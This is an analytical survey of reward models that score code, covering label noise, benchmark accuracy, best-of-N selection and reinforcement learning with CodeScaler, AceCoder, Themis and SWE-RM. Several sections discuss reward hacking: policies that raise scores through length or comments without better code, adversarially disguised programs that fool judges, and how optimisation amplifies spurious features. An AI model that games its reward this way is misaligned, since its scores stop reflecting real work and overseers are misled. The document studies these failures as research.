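A controlled experiment would start with contest problems that have reliable tests and, say, sixteen programs per problem from one policy. The reliable tests would supply the true labels for evaluation. For training, the researchers would make copies of the labels with one known kind of error in each:

- false passes on a random share of the wrong programs
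- false fails on a random share of the correct ones
- shared errors, made by changing some expected outputs to values that no program returns
- misreadings, made by replacing some expected outputs with those of a common wrong program

These experiments would need to add label errors before forming pairs, because independent errors on single programs reverse far fewer pairs. Such errors would have to affect 25 per cent of programs to reverse 10 per cent of the pairs with a real difference. Flipping 10 per cent of the pair labels and 10 per cent of the single-program labels would therefore put pairwise training at a large disadvantage.

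Each loss would then train the same starting model on two selections of data.

| Loss | Full data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Every program | Only programs in the wide-gap pairs, weighted by how often they appear |
| Pairwise | Every pair with different labels | Only the wide-gap pairs |

In the right-hand column, both losses are applied to the same programs equally often, so a difference between them comes from the loss. Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of selection. The losses are harder to compare in the left-hand column because the Bradley-Terry loss can't use problems on which all labels agree. Value difference regression would make a useful third row because it can fit a difference of zero, so it could use those problems.

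The researchers would have to tune the learning rate separately for each loss and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would also have to measure ranking within each problem, to avoid the difficulty with pooled scores in *MARTI-MARS²*. They would measure noise tolerance as the drop in ranking performance from clean to noisy labels. If the pointwise model fell from 80 to 76 and the pairwise model from 76 to 74, the pairwise model would be more tolerant of noise, but the pointwise model would still be the better one to use.

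For a flexible model with plenty of data, the theory predicts that the pairwise and pointwise losses will perform similarly under random errors, that the pairwise loss will do better under some shared errors, and that misreadings will harm both.

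## How code reward models are evaluated

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which it gives the preferred program the higher score. Random scores would get half of the pairs right. If each pair is a random correct program and a random wrong one for the same problem, pairwise accuracy is the model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) for that problem.

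A model that writes its score as text often gives both programs the same grade, so its accuracy can fall well below chance if ties count as errors. For example, a judge that ties on half of the pairs and guesses on the rest scores 25 per cent. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), various models gave both programs the same grade in about half of the comparisons when they graded one program at a time.

### Why accurate models can select badly

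Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but best-of-N sampling depends only on which program scores highest. Suppose a tenth of a policy's programs are correct. Reward model X scores 5 per cent of the wrong programs above every correct one and the rest below every correct one, so its pairwise accuracy is 95 per cent. Reward model Y scores a fifth of the correct programs below every wrong one and the rest above every wrong one, so its accuracy is only 80 per cent.

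| Programs sampled | At least one is correct | X picks a correct one | Y picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| 8 | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| 16 | 81% | 40% | 74% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 5% | 99.5% |

About three of the 64 programs are of the kind that X overrates, and one is enough to make it select an incorrect program. Y fails to recognise some correct programs, but it needs to recognise only one to select correctly.

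*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every program correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Accuracy is also a reasonable guide to best-of-N performance in practice. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to give larger best-of-N gains on HumanEval, though all the programs came from one 13-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy is a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for such training.

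### The Themis benchmark and training data

Earlier benchmarks tested code reward models mostly on short Python exercises. Themis (Paul and colleagues, May 2026) tests them in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby) and on five criteria. It has 8,866 preference pairs. RM-Bench has 2,052 code samples and the original RewardBench has 984, according to *RM-OPD* (2026).

| Criterion | Pairs | Share from newly collected commits |
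|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 17% |
| Speed | 1,309 | 18% |
| Memory use | 289 | 87% |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 91% |
| Security | 991 | 78% |

The other pairs come from existing datasets, such as buggy and repaired contest solutions, or slow and fast programs for the same task.

The team first searched GitHub for single-file commits whose messages contained terms such as "memory leak" or "sql injection". They trained a classifier for each criterion on the results, then used the classifiers to find more commits. For the benchmark, they kept only accepted, unreverted commits from June 2019 to January 2021, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues. Several language models then rated each change from 1 to 5 for how much it improved the code on the criterion and how little else it changed. For each commit that passed,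 a model wrote a request that either version of the code could plausibly answer. The team did not run the code at any stage.

The main training set has about 354,000 pairs. About 127,000 are commits collected the same way, but from before March 2019 and from different projects. Another 77,000 come from a code-search dataset and rank a program that matches a query above a similar one that doesn't. For 55,000 more, a model inserted bugs into existing answers. Most of the rest are security fixes written by models and contest solutions that differ in speed or memory use, many by a factor of at least five. Only 2,896 pairs come from CodeScaler's test results, and in these the rejected program passes most of its tests. The team removed near-duplicates, very long or trivial programs, and any request that shared 13 consecutive words with the benchmark.

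The six scalar reward models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and are all built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Each was trained first on about 110,000 pairs, mostly general assistant answers and code-search results, and then on the code pairs. In the second stage, 65 per cent of the examples came with an instruction naming the one criterion that mattered, 20 per cent with an instruction listing all the criteria, and 15 per cent with no instruction. Training used the Bradley-Terry loss with two added terms. One trains the model to predict the text of the preferred program, as in CodePMP. The other keeps the two scores in a pair centred near zero, which limits the drift that the Bradley-Terry loss allows.

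### Results by criterion

The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent. Athene-RM-70B is a general-purpose model and had the highest average of the earlier models.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 |
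| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| AceCoder, 7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that earlier reward models are largely unusable for anything but correctness. Their results support this more strongly for speed, where no earlier model scored above 67.1 per cent, than for security, where the best scored 78.3 per cent.

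Even on correctness, the earlier models did well mainly on contest problems and short exercises. CodeScaler's 8-billion-parameter model ranked 99.0 per cent of the HumanEval-based pairs correctly and 97.5 per cent of those from LeetCode-style debugging problems, but only 75.9 per cent of the bug fixes from commits. AceCoder's smaller model fell from 96.2 per cent on the HumanEval pairs to 65.1 per cent on the commits. Older benchmarks did not expose this weakness because models scored near 100 per cent.

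One small set has 37 pairs in which the wrong program passes most of its tests, a kind of comparison that AceCoder's pair rule leaves out. CodeScaler ranked 43.2 per cent of these pairs correctly, and the largest Themis model 89.2 per cent. With so few pairs, CodeScaler's result is consistent with guessing.

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size in the Themis series, though the last increase, from 14 to 32 billion parameters, added only 0.6 points. The smallest model was more accurate across all pairs than several general models more than 100 times its size. It trailed them on correctness but made up the difference on the other four criteria.

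AceCoder's results warrant caution. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.7 per cent on correctness, nearly 9 points below its 7-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model selected programs better in Zeng and colleagues' own tests. Paul and colleagues found that both models had accuracies of 23 to 24 per cent on the original RewardBench. A scalar model seldom gives tied scores, so accuracy that far below chance could mean the evaluation set-up did not suit the models.

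### Transfer between languages and criteria

Paul and colleagues tested transfer between programming languages by training the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs from different sets of languages. Training on all eight languages gave 85.3 per cent accuracy, Java alone 81.4 and Python alone 78.6. The model trained on Python alone did nearly as well on JavaScript (83.4) as on Python (86.0), but dropped to 69.5 on C# and 69.8 on C++. The model trained on Java alone did better on those two, scoring 78.5 and 79.6. The paper describes the differences between languages as small, which is fair for the model trained on all eight but not for the one trained on Python alone.

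Criteria could interfere with one another when a model is trained on several, because a change that makes a program faster may also make it harder to read. Telling the model which criterion to apply improved accuracy somewhat, to 89.8 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent when the same model received the list of all criteria and 87.9 per cent for a version trained without instructions.

Models trained on a single criterion did worse than the full model even on that criterion, by 1.4 points for correctness and 15 for readability. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that training on one criterion helps with the others, but the full model also had more training pairs, which could account for some of the gain. Merging the weights of the five single-criterion models gave only 77.1 per cent. The team attributes this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say constrains the scale of scores too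 loosely, so the five models ended up with very different scales.

### Ranking lists and resisting disguised programs

In a further test, reward models with higher pairwise accuracy were not always better at ranking programs. The team collected 40 programs for each contest problem, written by several language models in C++, Java and Python. They ran the programs on the problems' tests, then measured how well each reward model placed fully correct programs in its top ten (Hits@10) and how closely its whole ranking correlated with the test results.

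The adversarial test in the last column comes from *Aletheia* (2026). It uses pairs of correct and incorrect programs, labelled by running tests, and alters both to exploit known biases of model judges, so that the incorrect program looks better and the correct one looks worse. The figures in every column except the first are averages over the three languages.

| Reward model | Correctness pairs (%) | Hits@10 (%) | Rank correlation | Adversarial pairs (%) |
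|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 97.9 | 0.51 | 82.2 |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 95.4 | 0.44 | 73.4 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 95.3 | 0.44 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 87.3 | 91.1 | 0.38 | 57.1 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 27.3 | 0.02 | 53.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 82.1 | 34.6 | 0.35 | 47.5 |

Athene-RM-70B and CodeScaler have almost the same pairwise accuracy on correctness, but Athene-RM-70B scores 27.3 on Hits@10 and CodeScaler scores 95.3. If a list of 40 programs contains one correct program, a random order puts it in the top ten 25% of the time, so Athene-RM-70B did little better than chance, or worse than chance if the lists contained more correct programs.

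The two columns use different data as well as different measures. People wrote nearly all the programs in the correctness pairs, while language models wrote the ones in the lists. Comparing Athene-RM-8B with Skywork's model avoids this problem, because both ranked the same lists. Their rank correlations are close, at 0.35 and 0.38, but Skywork's Hits@10 is more than twice as high. Athene-RM-8B seems to order most of a list about as well as Skywork's model but to put wrong programs at the top, as reward model X does in the invented example.

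Increasing model size improved accuracy more on adversarially disguised programs than on ordinary benchmark pairs. From the smallest Themis model to the largest, accuracy rose from 52.1 to 82.2 per cent on the disguised programs and from 79.3 to 91.8 per cent on the benchmark. Paul and colleagues claim that Themis has the best adversarial robustness of any model they tested, but this is true only of the two largest Themis models. At 8 billion parameters, Themis and CodeScaler are level, and at the two smaller sizes that both offer, CodeScaler is about 2 points ahead. CodeScaler was trained on test results from contest problems, so Themis's broader training data gave it no advantage in this comparison.

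### Human votes on running programs

People who have used a program can judge qualities that tests don't check, such as the look of a web page. *BigCodeArena*, from October 2025, describes a website where a user types a request and two anonymous language models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows them together once both have finished, so the faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the results, edit the code and run it again before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad".

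Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, in ten programming languages. The researchers also recruited 15 experienced volunteers to contribute. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code was run.

BigCodeReward uses these votes to test model judges. A judge reads the user's requests and the two final answers, then chooses the first, the second or a tie, which here includes "both bad". With three options, uniform guessing would be right a third of the time, so the scores aren't comparable with those on Themis. The researchers tested 15 judges that accept images, first with the code alone and then with the programs' output added as text logs, plots or screenshots.

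| Judge | Code only (%) | With output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with the votes more often when they saw the output, by 5.3 points on average. The gains were often largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement rose from 56.4 to 76.5 per cent.

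Both exceptions were InternVL3 models. The larger one fell by 10.5 points overall and by 20.5 on creative coding. The researchers see this as instability in handling text and images together. The results by topic support this explanation, because both models improved on algorithmic problem solving, where the output is probably mostly text, and got worse on every other topic.

Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes. For interactive programs, the judges saw only an initial screenshot, while the users could try the program out. Each vote also reflects one user's taste, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target.

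### What labels from tests leave out

Suppose two programs sort a list correctly, one in a second and the other in a minute, and the time limit allows both. Their pass rates are equal, so pairing rules based on pass rates don't pair them, and pointwise training gives them the same label. These labels don't train a reward model to prefer the faster program. The Themis model trained only on correctness pairs, not all of them from tests, shows the same limitation, with 90.3 per cent accuracy on correctness and 58.8 per cent on speed. Developers who want to reward speed, security or readability therefore need separate labels for those qualities.

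Benchmark labels can also contain the errors described earlier for training labels. Randomly reversed pairs only shrink the measured gaps between reward models, but an error shared by the benchmark and the training data can change the models' order. Suppose that in 10 of 100 benchmark pairs, the tests miss a certain bug and the buggy program is labeled as better. A perfect model scores 90. Another model has learned from similar tests to overlook the bug, so it agrees with those 10 labels. If it makes five mistakes on the other 90 pairs, it scores 95, although it ranks only 85 pairs correctly.

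Removing overlapping problems doesn't prevent this, because the error lies in how the labels are made. Themis separates its training and benchmark commits by date and project, but it labels both the same way, always marking the later version as better. On readability, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 90.2 per cent on the benchmark commits but 59.4 on 128 pairs from an outside dataset, whose labels relied on a static analyser. Athene-RM-70B also fell, from 77.5 to 53.9, so the outside pairs may be harder, but Themis's lead shrank from 12.8 points to 5.5. On EvalPerf, an outside set of speed comparisons, Themis kept a lead of nearly 12 points, which suggests its gains on speed depend less on its labelling method.

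Tests of how well an evaluator selects the best program have the same problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) measures how often an evaluator picks the best of up to four programs on 104 long coding tasks, where the best program is the one that scores highest on the benchmark's own tests. If an evaluator rejected the top-scoring program because of a bug those tests miss, its correct decision would be counted as a mistake.

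## Using the reward model to select and train programs

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change it. CodeScaler's experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes a group of eight programs for each problem and every program receives a reward. The algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*:

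advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes the tokens in programs with a positive advantage more likely and those in programs with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy keep the changes gradual.

Suppose a group has four programs, two correct and two wrong. Test rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1. A reward model that scores the programs 9, 8, 3 and 2 gives advantages of 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, so the policy moves in nearly the same direction. The two kinds of reward differ more when all four programs fail, because the test rewards are then equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Reward model scores of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9 still give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This helps if the top program is closer to a solution.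 But because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, a lead of 0.1 gives that program a larger advantage than either correct program received in the first example. If the lead is noise, the update reinforces a program that is no better than the others.

Optimisation tests a reward model harder than selection does. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times a measure of its drift from the starting policy π₀. The best possible policy is then

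π*(program) ∝ π₀(program) · exp(reward / β)

Suppose 1 per cent of the starting policy's programs have a feature that raises their score by 2 without making them more likely to be correct. In best-of-8 sampling, about 8 per cent of problems will have at least one such program among their samples. With β = 0.5, the exponential multiplies the odds of the feature by e⁴, or about 55, so 36 per cent of the best policy's programs have it. With β = 0.25, 97 per cent do. The feature may also be so rare at first that the reward model's training and evaluation pairs contain no example of it.

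### AceCoder's reward model against its own tests

Zeng and colleagues trained three policies by reinforcement learning, once with each of two rewards. The first reward was the score from their 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the second was 1 if a program passed all the filtered tests for its question and 0 otherwise. They used the quarter of AceCoder's questions with lower pass rates and more varied results, sampled eight programs per question, and made one pass through the data. The table gives averages over the same nine benchmark scores as in their best-of-N experiments.

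| Starting policy | Before training | Learned reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The learned reward did slightly better for one policy and worse for the other two. The 0.6-point gaps in the first and last rows are small enough to be chance. The 3.2-point gap for the base model, which had no instruction tuning, is less likely to be. With the learned reward, that model's HumanEval score rose from 61.6 to 83.5, almost as much as with the test reward. But four of its five scores on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench fell, whereas four of the five rose with the test reward.

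Zeng and colleagues attribute the worse results to "potential reward hacking", but they give no evidence beyond the benchmark scores. With reward hacking, the reward-model score would keep rising during training while the share of programs that pass the tests stalled or fell. They report neither curve and give no example of a bad program with a high score. The reward model may instead have been inaccurate on this policy's programs from the start. Its training pairs came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the policy, a base model, probably formats its answers differently.

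For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the reward model to choose the best of 64 programs added 2.6 points to greedy decoding, while training on the same reward model's scores added 0.1. This fits the view that optimisation is harder than selection. However, training on the test reward added only 0.7 points, so the short training run or the policy's earlier tuning may have limited the gains from both rewards.

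### How CodeScaler builds its reward

The CodeScaler reward model starts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model. Zhu and colleagues took their problems from DeepCoder, which includes only problems with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these problems for 250 steps of reinforcement learning with test rewards and saved the programs it wrote. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and built pairs from the rest using the strict rule. This produced 52,574 pairs, about a sixth as many as AceCoder has. They then added pairs in which the rejected program solves a different problem, so that a policy can't earn a high score with good but irrelevant code. They trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss for three passes over the data.

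The irrelevant programs made up about 30 per cent of the augmented data. Adding them lowered the reward model's average score for irrelevant code from −6.9 to −14.9, and raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990 on a test set that included such code. Zhu and colleagues don't report a reinforcement learning run without these pairs, so it isn't known whether a policy would have exploited the weaker penalty for irrelevant code.

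They also protect the reward during policy training. A test run rejects broken code automatically, but a reward model may give a high score to a plausible program that doesn't parse. Their pipeline therefore accepts an answer only if it contains a single code block and Python can parse the code. Any other answer gets a reward of 0. For valid code, the reward is

reward = log(1 + e^score)

which is always above 0. Without this step, a valid program with a score of −2 would earn less than an unparseable one. The formula turns −2 into 0.13 and leaves high scores almost unchanged, with 10.94 still 10.94. Irrelevant code with a score of −14.9 earns less than a millionth, which is practically the same as broken code.

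### Gains over test rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared their reward with binary test rewards on DeepCoder and on two synthetic datasets, KodCode and rStarCoder, in which language models wrote the tests. The table shows the average over four benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces), with eight programs per problem. The untrained policies averaged 24.96 at 8 billion parameters and 31.79 at 14 billion.

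| Training problems | Policy | Test reward | CodeScaler reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.01 | 38.56 | 1.55 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.12 | 43.35 | 4.23 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.54 | 35.26 | 1.72 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.73 | 39.44 | 1.71 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.43 | 36.07 | 0.64 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.42 | 40.60 | 2.18 |

(The paper's opening comparison of test rewards on DeepCoder and KodCode gives averages of 14.41 and 11.51, the figures quoted earlier, instead of 37.01 and 33.54. It doesn't explain the difference.)

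The learned reward outperformed test rewards in all six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores, which distinguish between programs that get the same test result. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, and the largest gain, 4.23 points, may partly reflect a poor baseline. With test rewards on DeepCoder, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 75.45 on MBPP, slightly below the smaller policy's 76.01, although it had started more than 9 points ahead. MBPP accounts for over a third of the 4.23-point gain.

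The DeepCoder rows also don't show that the reward model can replace tests, because it was trained on test results from those same problems. Building it took a full reinforcement learning run with test rewards before the second run could begin. The KodCode and rStarCoder rows are better evidence that the reward model works on new problems, though the tests it was compared with there were weaker.

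The main practical attraction of a code reward model is that it allows training on problems that have no tests. The team had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems from combinations of programming concepts and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained on this mixture averaged 39.60. The paper's headline gain of 14.64 points is measured from the untrained policy. Training on DeepCoder alone brought the average to 38.56, so the problems without tests added about one point.

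Two other reward models did badly on the same mixture. With Skywork's model, answers grew extremely long, rewards dropped rapidly and training collapsed. With AceCoder's, training did not collapse, but the policy got steadily worse.

### Why CodeScaler did better than AceCoder

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on DeepCoder, AceCoder's reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 24.96 to 33.19. The tests raised it by 3.8 points more. Several differences between the two reward models could explain this.

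The extraction and reward formula explain only part of CodeScaler's advantage over Skywork's model. Skywork's model produced an average of 29.33 without these protections and 32.00 with them, a gain of 2.7 points. CodeScaler, which has the same starting network and protections, produced 38.56, so its training pairs contributed the other 6.6 points. Zhu and colleagues didn't test AceCoder's model with the protections, but the same 2.7-point gain would have left it about a point behind the tests.

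A CodeScaler model with 1.7 billion parameters led to a better policy than AceCoder's with 7 billion, so size does not explain the difference. The rule for forming preference pairs also seems to matter little, since the version of CodeScaler that counted pass rates above 0.7 as good still beat the test reward by 0.9 points.

The quality of the tests matters more. The team built another reward model from programs and test results on KodCode, whose tests are synthetic like AceCoder's. They then used it to train the 8-billion-parameter policy on rStarCoder.

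| Reward for training on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary test reward | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model from KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model from DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The reward model trained on KodCode did worse than the test reward on two of the three benchmarks, as AceCoder's did for two of its three policies. The KodCode model had also learned from programs that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, so that source of programs isn't enough on its own. However, KodCode differs from DeepCoder in its problems as well as its tests, and its problems may be easier.

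The source of the programs in the preference pairs could still matter. CodeScaler's pairs come from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so they include the kinds of program that the policy moves towards later in training. AceCoder's come from a model that has had no such training. No experiment compares the two sources on the same problems.

AceCoder's model was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had been trained to score functions for short questions, while Zhu and colleagues' prompt asks for complete programs that read input and print the answer.

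### Different rankings for selection and training

The same experiments show that selection results can be a poor predictor of training results. The table gives the average benchmark score when each reward model picks one of eight programs, and the average for the 8-billion-parameter policy after training on that reward model's scores.

| Reward model | Best of 8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
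| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCoder, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

The smallest CodeScaler model was the worst at selection, yet training with it produced a better policy than training with Skywork's or AceCoder's model. The protections can't explain the whole reversal, since Skywork's model reached only 32.00 with them. Part of the difference may come from the programs each reward model scored, because the two columns use different policies.

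CodeScaler can be only slightly better than a good general reward model at selecting programs. On HumanEval problems in five programming languages, choosing one of eight programs written by Qwen3-8B gave an average score of 30.7 per cent with CodeScaler and 30.0 with Skywork's model, compared with 26.3 for a single attempt. CodeScaler's lead was larger on contest problems. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's CodeContests score from 15.90 to 21.76, while AceCoder's model raised it to 20.08 and Skywork's to 19.67.

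Zhu and colleagues say CodeScaler selects programs about as accurately as CURE, which writes and runs tests and takes about ten times as long. They show this comparison mainly in charts, but on LiveCodeBench, CURE scores 43.63 in the text and CodeScaler scores 41.29 in a separate table, so tests may still have a small lead there. A developer can also combine tests with a reward model. In *MARTI-MARS²*, the reward model chooses only among programs that have already passed the public tests.

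### Signs of reward hacking

To check for reward hacking, CodeScaler extended one run from 250 to 650 steps. The reward model's score and the share of correct programs both kept rising, which makes serious hacking unlikely over that period. The AceCoder paper lacks this kind of evidence. Milder hacking, in which some of the increase in score comes from features unrelated to correctness, is still possible, as is hacking in longer runs.

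The team also looked for features that a policy might exploit. In 347 groups of programs, the top-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28 per cent longer than correct top-scoring programs and contained 37 per cent more algorithmic keywords. In 166 other groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct, and these programs were half as long as incorrect lowest-scoring ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reward model gives higher scores partly for length rather than quality.

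The comparison doesn't establish that length affects the score, because it mixes problems of different difficulty. Hard problems need longer programs and have more wrong answers, so wrong programs would tend to be longer even if length had no effect on the score.

One of their examples compares two programs for the same problem, which is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters, which counts the black balls to the left of each white ball, scored 3.97. A program of 661 characters, which counts the black balls on the right and so solves the opposite task, scored 7.53. The longer program has a comment on almost every step, so the comments could explain its higher score as easily as the length. A policy that learned to write longer programs or add comments would raise its reward without writing better code.

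### Training directly on the pairs

A developer can avoid a separate reward model by training the policy on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method follows from the formula for the best policy π* given earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β · log(π*(program) / π₀(program)) + a constant for the problem

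A policy therefore implies a reward for every program, which depends on how much more likely the program has become since the start of training. When this reward replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, the constant cancels, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β · [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))] )

where y₊ is the preferred program, y₋ the rejected one, and π the policy in training. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred program by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, then with β = 0.1 the bracket contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall when both programs become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more.

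When the policy trains directly on a fixed set of pairs, the developer runs the tests only once, to build the pairs, and the policy doesn't have to write new programs during training. The policy also can't learn to write programs that a separate scorer overrates. But this training doesn't correct new mistakes that the policy starts to make, and any pair that labels the worse program as better trains the policy directly towards that program.

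*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed training directly on preference pairs built from test results, instead of turning the results into rewards for reinforcement learning. PLUM and DSTC also do this. In *CodeDPO* (2024), a model generates and validates its own pairs, without outside tests or a stronger model, and the pairs cover efficiency as well as correctness.

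*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* reports recent results for three small coding models that were already instruction-tuned. The training problems came from TACO and APPS. Besides direct preference optimization (DPO), the study tested Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad labels, and its own extension of KTO. The table shows the unweighted average of seven benchmark scores, in per cent.

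| Policy | Before training | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 51.1 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

Direct preference optimization improved all three, but by less than a point. The comparison with KTO isn't fully controlled, because KTO used twice the learning rate.

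The extension adds a loss term for each function, based on that function's own tests. Training on a program with three good functions and one bad one then lowers the probability of the bad function without penalizing the rest. To check that the function labels identify the real fault, the researchers took failing programs that had both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing functions with reference versions. This repaired 74.9 per cent of the programs, compared with 32.9 per cent when they replaced the same number of functions at random and 1.2 per cent when they replaced functions that had passed.

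The paper reports the gains as relative improvements, which makes them look larger than they are. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, it reports an 11.3 per cent improvement over KTO for the 3-billion-parameter model. The score rose from 11.5 to 12.8 per cent, which is two more problems solved out of 148. The extension did beat KTO on this benchmark and on LiveCodeBench with each of three random seeds.

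Labels from a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, worked less well than labels from tests. They matched the test results on 94.1 per cent of the failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of the passing ones. Training on the judge's labels reduced performance, most clearly on the two hardest benchmarks.

### Reward models for changes to whole projects

To fix a bug in a real project, a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. It ends with a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's files. Testing a patch requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, so a learned scorer could save more effort here than on contest problems.

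Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that reads the agent's whole record of work. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The labels come from *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the original project and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pointwise training with cross-entropy teaches the model to answer YES if the patch passed and NO if it didn't. Its score is the probability of YES relative to NO. The method follows SWE-Gym, an earlier project with a similar reward model.

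The training records came from Qwen3-Coder and Claude models working on four collections of tasks. With fewer than 5,000 records, selection could get worse as the number of candidate patches grew. The gains from more data flattened out after about 25,000 records.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved when each method picks one of 32 attempts by the same agent. Agentless and one version of DeepSWE select by running generated tests. The other methods are reward models.

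| Selection method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless, tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE, tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE reward model | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0 | 74.6 |

Much of SWE-RM's lead may come from how much text it can read. Earlier reward models for this task mostly had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which is enough for only 12.5 per cent of the agents' records. When Shum and colleagues applied that limit to SWE-RM, the attempts it selected solved 67.4 per cent of the tasks, about the same as a single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could read every record, and the attempts it selected solved 74.4 per cent.

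The labels and the benchmark both rely on fail-to-pass tests, which can have the flaws OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. If the reward model learned to favour patches that resemble the official fix, this would appear as an improvement on the benchmark.

For reinforcement learning, the team combined the reward model with the tests. With s for the model's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

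- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

A passing patch earns between 1 and 2, and a failing one between 0 and 1, so the reward model can never rank a failing patch above a passing one. It only orders patches with the same test result, which gives the policy a training signal even when every attempt passes or every attempt fails. A policy that learns to exploit the reward model can gain at most one point, which is the least a passing patch can earn.

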